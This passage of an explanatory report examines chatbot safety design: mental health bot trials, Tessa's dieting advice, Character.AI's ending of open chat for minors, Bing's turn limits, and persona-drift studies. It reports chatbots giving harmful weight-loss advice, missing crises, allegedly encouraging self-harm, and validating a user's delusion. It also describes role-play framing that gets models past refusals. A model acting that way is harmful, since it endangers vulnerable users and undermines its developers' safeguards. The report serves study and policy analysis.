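A separate meta-analysis in adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), found a similar pattern for depression. Scripted bots had a small but statistically significant effect, and bots that retrieved stored replies had a larger one. The effect of generative bots was potentially large but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

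Individual trials of generative bots have had mixed results. The best known tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College bot that holds open-ended conversations based on CBT techniques. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) reports that the trial involved 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four and eight weeks, Therabot's users had improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. Some of the benefit may have come from attention and hope, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Clinicians also supervised the bot's messages, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary app.

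*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 299 adults who used a generative bot from Slingshot AI. Depression and anxiety fell considerably on average within ten weeks, but 57% of the users were in a group that didn't respond. The study had no comparison group, and people who seek help when they feel especially bad often improve anyway.

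In a trial with new and expectant mothers, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year, according to *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026). Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes the bot as a health chatbot, so the result may not apply to one designed to deliver therapy.

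None of these trials used a scripted bot as the comparison. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a 2026 trial by Kuta, Novak and colleagues, didn't either. It compared a generative therapy bot with ChatGPT and with assessments alone. A future trial could fill this gap by testing scripted and generative versions of the same course of exercises, as Woebot Health did, but follow people's symptoms for months.

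### Safety beyond Woebot

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative bots designed for mental health. The most common safeguards were extra training on selected material (12 studies) and instructions in the prompt (nine studies). Fewer added separate filters, scripted exercises or a library of approved answers.

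Some designs switch to a script when a high-risk topic comes up. One assistant used separate software to detect topics such as self-harm, then bypassed ChatGPT and sent a prewritten reply with details of crisis lines. The reply is predictable, but the user gets it only if the software detects the topic.

HopeBot, a bot that gives people a standard depression questionnaire, had no such switch. Its prompt fixed the order of the questions and told the model not to stray from them, but a set order evidently doesn't make a model recognise a crisis. When HopeBot received simulated suicidal messages, it gave generic reassurance and didn't direct the person to emergency care.

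Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that bots with several layers of protection were safer than those relying mainly on prompts. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. None of the 21 studies defined what counted as a harmful event in this setting, and only two formally monitored for them, so a bot with no reported failures may have had some that nobody looked for. Those two studies were the Woebot and Therabot trials. In the Therabot trial, staff had to step in 13 times to correct replies such as inappropriate medical advice.

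Clinicians can't read every message in an app with millions of users. The review suggests that software could flag the riskiest conversations for people to check. This makes human oversight feasible, but if the software misses a crisis, the clinician won't see it either.

Researchers also lack good safety data on the older scripted bots. Few studies made safety a main outcome, partly because developers had chosen the content in advance and considered it predictable. But a script can be harmful even if an expert approved each sentence, because a comforting sentence that is right for one user can be dangerous for another whose message the bot has misunderstood.

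### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the version the researchers tested could give only a limited number of prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they chose this design because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), she said Tessa was "not an open-ended tool".

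According to WMAR, a Baltimore television station, two small studies found that the scripted version of Tessa reduced concerns about weight, but its ability to understand people and respond appropriately was limited.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, added a question-and-answer feature in 2022 that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

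In May 2023, as NEDA was preparing to close its human helpline, Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa. Maxwell had struggled with an eating disorder for years and worked as a consultant in the field. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary dieting advice, but Maxwell explained that a focus on weight loss fuels eating disorders. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than 24 hours later.

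Maxwell was testing the bot, so the incident is evidence that it gave dangerous advice, not that it made a patient ill. It is also not a controlled comparison of the scripted and generative versions. Nobody has published how often each version gave bad advice, and Cass's safeguards may have been much weaker than Woebot's.

Tessa's script may also have contained bad advice. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity showed NEDA messages in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with healthy ones. Cass said that this text was prewritten. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it or that it was part of their original program. Cass could remove the text once someone had reported it, but blocking one bad answer from a generative model may not stop it from giving similar advice in different words.

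The dispute also exposes a problem with relying on a script for safety. Users typed into a text box before and after the change, so they had no obvious way to tell that Tessa could now write its own replies, and NEDA says it didn't know either. A charity that relies on a scripted bot therefore needs a contract and technical controls that stop the operator from replacing the script without permission, and it needs to retest the bot after every update.

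### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had announced that April. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. According to Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), this was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI, and language models made it worse because the FDA hadn't explained how developers should test products built on them.

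Golden and Aboujaoude also see the closure as a sign that demand has shifted to generative systems. That may be true, but neither explanation is evidence that Woebot's scripts were unsafe or ineffective. The company's existing product was expensive to authorise, its newer version had no clear path to authorisation, and people could already discuss their problems with ChatGPT.

Another founder, Joe Braidwood of Yara AI, closed his generative app for the opposite reason. He decided that such bots were dangerous for people in crisis, even when trained on mental health material, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). He based this judgment on experience with one product, not on a trial, but he had a commercial reason to conclude otherwise.

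Many of the remaining products mix the two approaches. Wysa began as a scripted bot, and its company now describes the design as generative AI "in a deterministic framework", meaning that ordinary software controls the structure and the model writes within it. Clare, another therapy bot, matches what people type to fixed CBT exercises and uses a language model for the conversation around them. This keeps the main strength of Woebot's generative version, understanding people's problems, and still lets clinicians check the exercises in advance. The model's wording remains a risk, as the reply about the hangover showed.

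### Regulators

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, confirmed in November 2026 that no chatbot has FDA authorisation for mental health care. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* adds that some guardrails may be ineffective and that experts consider it too early to replace professional care with any chatbot.

The FDA has begun working out its position. In November 2025, its advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that the advisers made recommendations on evidence before approval, monitoring afterwards, labelling and how such a device would fit into clinical care. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative medical devices in general.

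Under the FDA's paper, risk would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that idea but wants refinements. Like the older scales of automation, the FDA's approach considers how much the machine decides. Under this approach, a bot that chats freely about sleep could carry less risk than a form that changes someone's medication without notifying them.

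The FDA has already cleared one device with a language model that talks to patients, UpDoc's insulin app. The law firm Steptoe explains that the model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates doses under a plan set by the patient's doctor. Therapy is harder to divide this way because the conversation is a large part of the treatment, whereas ordinary software can calculate and check an insulin dose.

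Some American states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Golden and Aboujaoude report that Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI systems from delivering therapy, and that Rhode Island and Maine followed in 2026. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure and privacy safeguards, while California and New York require crisis detection and referral. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that qualify as medical devices as high-risk. British and American officials were still discussing better frameworks for generative products in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

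Many of the state laws don't cover general-purpose chatbots, even though people widely use them for emotional support. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. A law that covers only products sold as therapy could remove a bot with set exercises and a crisis check, while its users could still turn to an open-ended chatbot.

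## Character.AI's replacement of open chat for minors

Many teenagers use chatbots for company rather than therapy. On Character.AI, people exchange messages with characters such as Socrates or a "muscular boyfriend", all played by a language model, and can create their own. In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from chatting with the characters and offered them interactive stories instead. This is a rare case of a large consumer product replacing open conversation with a narrow interface for safety reasons, though it was not set up as an experiment.

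### The lawsuits and the announcement

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarises her claim that chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. In September 2025, a law firm filed three more suits, including one for the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide after apparently using the chatbots, according to Local News Matters.

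Two families in Texas alleged that a chatbot had told a young user to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

Garcia's claims never went to trial. The company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including hers, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published in Egypt Independent. Chat logs can show what a character wrote to a child, but it is much harder to establish how far the messages contributed to a death.

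By the autumn of 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was also asking seven companies how their chatbots affect children. On 29 October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the problem is a long, intimate exchange with a character, even a filter that removes every obscene or dangerous sentence won't solve it.

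Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, had relied on a weaker protection, a notice that the chats were role-play. He told Wired, in an interview that Futurism quotes, that the app displayed this clearly, so nobody would go deep into a chat believing the character was an actual companion. But people can become attached to a character they know is fictional, and a notice does nothing to prevent that.

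### What the company changed

Between the announcement and the deadline, under-18s could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company said it would lower over the following weeks. Character.AI began removing open chat on 24 November, starting in the United States, and launched Stories the next day. Teenagers kept their accounts. They could still make images and videos and read their old chats, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

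To start a story, the user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or lets the software generate one, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. The AI tells the story and regularly stops for the user to choose what happens next. A user can replay a story with different choices and share the ending.

TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reviews a ready-made story about a vampire princess who works in a magical café while hiding from the Royal Guards. Each part had an illustration, and at fixed points the reviewer had to pick one of three actions. He found this "a bit restrictive" and compared it to the adventure gamebooks he had read as a teenager.

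| | Open chat | Stories | Harm the change could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Any message | Characters, genre and premise, then listed choices | Private disclosures that a character can exploit; steering a character towards sex or violence |
| Output | Any reply the model's training and filters let through | Illustrated story, still guided by AI | Personal appeals to the user |
| Action | Nothing outside the app | Nothing outside the app | None |
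| Order | User and character, turn by turn | Software sets when the user chooses | Gradual escalation |
| Session | No set end | A story with an ending, which the user can replay | Attachment to one character |

Stories should be most effective at preventing emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for a chatbot and distress without it. A character in an open chat can ask about the user's day, remember an argument with a parent and say that it missed them. In Stories, a teenager who has only three choices can't tell a character about the argument, so the character can't sympathise. Character.AI also says Stories won't reuse sensitive material from old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025).

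The format offers less protection against unsuitable content, because nobody can check every AI-written story in advance. Users also write the premise in free text, so they can ask for a violent or sexual plot, and the company must rely on its filters to block it. The format also does not prevent heavy use, since a user can finish one story and immediately start another.

The narrow choices also remove a possible route to help. Suppose Leo, who is 15, is thinking about hurting himself. In an open chat he could tell a character, which might encourage him to do it or point him to a helpline. In Stories he can decide only whether the princess hides in the kitchen or runs, so the AI can't respond to his feelings, well or badly. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reported that Character.AI announced new measures in 2026 to direct users who express thoughts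 of self-harm towards support, but these can help only users who have somewhere to express such thoughts.

### Finding out who is under 18

These restrictions protect only the teenagers whom the company identifies as minors. Before the change, it relied mostly on the birth date users entered, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned was easy to falsify. At first, the company estimated ages partly from the kinds of character people chose to talk to. It then combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as the identity checker Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

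Anand said about 20 million people used the platform each month and fewer than 10% of them gave an age under 18. Suppose 1.8 million users had done so, and another 500,000 minors had claimed to be adults. Character.AI could easily move the first group to Stories because they had already given their age. If the new checks caught 80% of the second group, the ban would work for most minors but leave 100,000 with open chat. Those 100,000 would probably include many of the teenagers the ban was most meant to protect, because those most attached to their characters have the strongest reason to get round the checks.

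State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, made a similar complaint in a court notice in October 2026. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports their objections that the ban was voluntary, could be evaded, and did not cover Stories. They also said the company had probably recorded many minors as adults because of poor age checks between 2022 and 2025.

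### What happened next

The company's recent statements do not report how many minors evaded the checks, how many started using Stories, or whether their wellbeing changed. Its bankruptcy announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says only that a safe and engaging experience remains a priority.

Character.AI's usage figures alone wouldn't show what teenagers did instead. Those who spent fewer hours there might be sleeping more, seeing friends or using another chatbot. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents knowing. It points to the popularity among teenagers of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual role-play. Their popularity shows that teenagers have alternatives, but not how many left Character.AI because of the ban.

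Teenagers' first reactions were mixed, according to the TechCrunch article *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*. Some were upset to lose the chats but hoped the change would help them break a habit. People who post about an app online are not typical of its users, and posts from the first week don't show how teenagers felt months later.

Researchers might get better evidence by comparing the wellbeing of people who have just turned 18, who keep open chat, with that of people a few months younger, who lose it, before and after the ban. The two groups are otherwise much alike. Researchers could also compare American teenagers with those in countries where the ban came later, if the gap was long enough. Both comparisons would need reliable ages and information about what people did outside the app.

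Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 is weak evidence about whether companies can afford a narrower design. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the company's court papers, first reported by 404 Media. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. It also blamed its legal costs. Losing teenage users may have hurt, but the company was already spending far more than it earned.

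### A trial of assigned topics

The closest randomised evidence on emotional dependence comes from adults using ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman.

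The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of conversation:

- Open: participants talked about whatever they liked.
- Personal: they got a new prompt each day about their own life, such as what they felt grateful for.
- Non-personal: they got a daily prompt on a general subject, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

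Each participant also used one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. The combinations of topic and version made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those in open conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because the assignment was random, the topics probably caused these differences. Perhaps thinking about their lives every day made people more aware of what was missing, while a set exercise made the chatbot seem less like a friend. The trial didn't test that explanation.

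Non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers assigned the topic but not the amount of use. Long conversations about practical or general subjects may encourage dependence, but people who choose to spend an hour discussing history with a chatbot may also differ from people who spend an hour discussing their feelings.

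The results on time spent with the chatbot are also correlations. Across all versions and kinds of topic, people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and to spend less time with other people. Heavy use could cause all of this, but the reverse is also plausible. For example, a participant who went through a break-up in the second week might have felt lonely, stayed at home and talked to ChatGPT every evening. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't rule this out, because the break-up came later.

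The voice versions at first seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text did. The advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. So a designer can't assume that removing a humanlike voice makes a chatbot safer, though this finding also depends partly on how much people chose to use the chatbot.

### From adults to teenagers

The trial can't show whether removing open chat, as Character.AI did for minors, makes people less lonely or less dependent, even among adults. All the groups had open conversations with ChatGPT, including those with set topics, which the researchers assigned through instructions. No group used menus, read stories or went without a chatbot.

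The trial also differed from Character.AI in its users and product. Its participants were adults who had agreed to use a general assistant, mostly for a few minutes a day. Character.AI's teenagers chose characters they liked, and some had built relationships with them over months. Teenagers may be more vulnerable to such attachments, and role-play with a jealous boyfriend character encourages them in a way that asking an assistant about history doesn't. A small effect in the trial could be much larger on Character.AI. It could also be in the opposite direction, for example if a teenager with few friends benefits more from role-play than an adult does from a daily prompt.

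A milder alternative to the ban would let teenagers keep open chat but limit it to impersonal subjects, such as homework. The trial does not support the assumption that this would prevent attachment, and its result for heavy users suggests that it may not. This evidence is too weak to justify banning homework helpers, but a company that chose this design should measure dependence rather than assume there is none.

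The trial gives weaker support for the temporary two-hour limit. Longer use was associated with worse outcomes, but participants were not randomly assigned time limits. Most also spent far less than two hours, so the trial can't show whether two hours is a sensible limit. A better test would assign teenagers who already use a companion app to different daily limits, with their parents' consent and a plan for anyone in distress, and follow them for several months.

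### Protection and loss

The ban can be justified even if open chat rarely harms teenagers, provided the harm is as serious as a death and most users lose little from the restriction. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, considers companion chatbots an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. It worries that the chatbots confuse young people about what is real and create attachments that interfere with human relationships.

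Tests of the main alternative also help the supporters' case. OpenAI kept open conversation for teenagers and added safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found the product failed in five key areas. In conversations about suicide, disordered eating and losing touch with reality, it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a helpline or a professional. Safeguards can also weaken in long chats. But a story with three choices would not direct anyone to a helpline either, and it gives teenagers no place to mention a crisis, so the tests do not show that those in crisis would be better off with it.

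The strongest worry about the ban is its effect on teenagers who were already attached. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called it a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. The falling time limit gave them less than four weeks to adjust. If dependence is the reason for ending the chats, it is also a reason to end them gradually and offer help from a person. The company did announce a partnership with Koko, a charity that provides free emotional support online.

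Other teenagers may have lost something useful even though they weren't dependent on open chat. Common Sense Media acknowledges that talking to a companion that seems empathetic and doesn't judge can feel wonderful, and that at least two studies suggest such companions may ease loneliness, though it considers this evidence shaky. A teenager can feel better after a chat and still become lonelier over a year, particularly if the chats replace time with friends. Still, a shy teenager who practised difficult conversations with a character has lost that option, and choosing what happens next in a story is a poor replacement.

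Jain also objected that the ban didn't address the features that create dependence, for adults as well as children. Americans for Responsible Innovation names two such features, memory of past conversations and making the chatbot seem like a person. A company could remove these and keep free text. The chatbot would forget each conversation, avoid claiming feelings and decline romantic role-play, but Leo could still tell it that he wanted to hurt himself. TechRadar's reviewer also wanted a middle ground, though his reason was that Stories might bore teenagers. A trial comparing this plainer chat with Stories and with the original characters would provide much better evidence about which restriction matters than Character.AI's change can.

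### Rules on companion chat

The day before Character.AI's announcement, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. More than a year later, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm but leave them some choice about how.

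States have moved faster. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, allows minors to use them. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. The user can dismiss the reminder and carry on, so it restricts the session far less than Character.AI does. Several other states' chatbot safety laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

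By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of them copy measures that have failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children don't lose useful tools. That is a fair objection to a law broad enough to cover a homework helper, but parental controls do little for a child whose parents don't know about the app.

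Character.AI's ban on open chat for minors may depend on a new owner. On 2 December 2026, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Forty-two attorneys general had opposed the company's plan to sell users' chat histories, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). More than 2.1 million American accounts belonged to people registered as minors.

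The company says no under-18 accounts or data will pass to the buyer. If it can exclude only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors, the chats of minors recorded as adults could still be transferred, and those users could keep talking to their characters. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, but the announcement doesn't mention the ban on open chat. The attorneys general want any buyer to restrict open chat for minors and check ages by more than a birth date that users enter themselves.

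## Drift in long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with the new chatbot in its Bing search engine to five turns at a time, but people could still type whatever they liked. Character.AI went further and closed open chat to teenagers altogether.

### Bing's turn limit

Microsoft first released its Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, to a limited group of testers. Most responded well, but Bing insulted others or professed its love to them, Fortune (2023) reported. New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that one session unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire.

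Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, traced the drift to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suspected that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the messages it received.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the old conversation. Microsoft justified the cap in a later post, saying that the vast majority of testers found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

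Testers who wanted long conversations objected, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Four days after imposing the cap, Microsoft acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats back, and said it had acted because of "a handful of cases". It then raised the limit in steps (Huculak, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023; Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

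| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also added a turn counter under each reply, because users found it hard to predict when they would have to start again.

By mid-March, the limit allowed conversations as long as those that had caused the trouble, and by June it allowed twice that length. Either Microsoft had fixed the problem another way or it had decided the remaining risk was acceptable. Microsoft also made other changes alongside the cap. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Bing stopped discussing itself the same day the cap took effect. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which presents the cap as a remedy for "conversational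 drift", adds that the company was changing the product daily, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much the cap contributed.

OpenAI described a similar weakness in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI said it was strengthening the safeguards to prevent this. According to The Decoder, it later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, by its own measure.

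### Measuring persona drift inside a model

Neither company explained what changes in a model when it loses its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the change in three models whose developers have published them for anyone to run: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each word, and researchers can record them. Lu and colleagues used these numbers to find a direction that separates the model's default character from other roles:

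1. They told the model to play each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost. For each role they used five versions of the instruction and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers.
2. A second model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not.
3. They averaged the internal numbers over the remaining answers to get one typical pattern for each role.
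4. They asked the same questions without assigning a role, which gave the pattern for the default assistant.
5. They subtracted the average role pattern from the default pattern. The result is the Assistant Axis.

Suppose a model had only two internal numbers. If the default pattern is (8, 3) and the roles average (2, 3), the difference is (6, 0), so a reply's position on the axis depends only on the first number. A reply at (7, 9) is close to the default character, while a reply at (3, 3) has moved towards role-play.

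Moving a model along the axis changes its behaviour. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally still said it was a language model, but when the researchers pushed its internal numbers away from the default, it said it came from São Paulo. Pushing models towards the default made them less likely to answer harmful requests that came with instructions to play a villain.

Lu and colleagues then measured drift in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other models, including GPT-5, played the users. Each set had 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

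Across many roles, distance from the default correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and replies close to the default were very rarely harmful. But moving away from the default isn't harmful in itself. A model playing an angel was about as far from it as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In one test conversation, a user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from its default, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

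### Length or subject?

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, not on where the model was before. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. These results cast doubt on the idea that conversation length itself causes persona drift.

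Models can also return to their default within the same conversation. In one example, Qwen played a broker of inside information and consistently answered unethical questions. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to its normal range and then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time.

Long conversations may go wrong partly because they give people more time to reach emotional or philosophical subjects. A form with no place for those subjects would prevent this kind of drift at any length, but a person could raise them in the first message of even a five-turn open chat. What people write also depends on the model's earlier replies, and each side can encourage the other until the user writes something they wouldn't have written at the start.

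The simulated users are a weakness of Lu and colleagues' study. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and found that some models drew their partners towards their own style. A model playing a distressed user might influence the model being tested in the same way. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by using three different models as users and having people inspect the transcripts, but they acknowledge that a study with human users is still needed. The three models they tested were also much less capable than the leading ones.

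### Drift during practical work

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from long sessions with coding agents that a model can drift from its default character even when confined to practical tasks. Volunteers donated 57 real sessions, most of them software work. The researchers used one of these, with 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps by the agent, to compare 23 models from ten organisations.

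At 12 points in the coding session, the researchers gave a model a copy of the conversation so far, told it to set the coding aside, and asked it a short question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3.

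For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after the filler. The drift often appeared at the first measurement and did not build up steadily. It also persisted through compaction, in which software summarises the older parts of a conversation to save space. Across 169 compactions in the donated sessions, the average change in drift was 0.03 points.

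These answers are much milder than the ones that worried Microsoft. Typically, a model went from saying "I don't have preferences" to naming Python and praising its quick feedback. After the coding session, the four Anthropic models in the comparison also broke the format more often when asked for a single command with no introduction, and several other companies' models gave much longer answers. But when models continued the same coding job, the earlier session helped them fill in the details of their next action, probably because it contained useful facts about the job. Drift on personal questions therefore doesn't show that an agent has become worse at its work.

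The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges from different model families gave conflicting results on whether scores fell or rose. Their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. Their results were more consistent on which models drifted more. In a later test of models available in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing, so the problem persists in at least one newer model.

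The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Lu and colleagues recorded internal activity while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after hours of coding. Ding and colleagues also tried pushing a model along one internal direction, but this did not reproduce their scores, so the two methods may measure different things. Neither study tested a narrow interface. The programmers worked on a limited subject but could type anything.

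### A task in pieces

A model can lose track of its task while keeping its usual manner. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns.

One instruction was a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the other version, the model received the problem over five turns:

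1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, a model might reasonably answer three hours. The fifth message makes that answer wrong, so the model has to abandon it and recalculate. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, then rely too much on those answers.

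The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions across six tasks, and ran each case ten times. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed no more than one piece of the instruction per turn. As a control, they put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
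|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90 with the whole instruction would score about 55. When models received the pieces all at once in a bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original performance. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the instruction over several turns rather than from splitting and rewording it.

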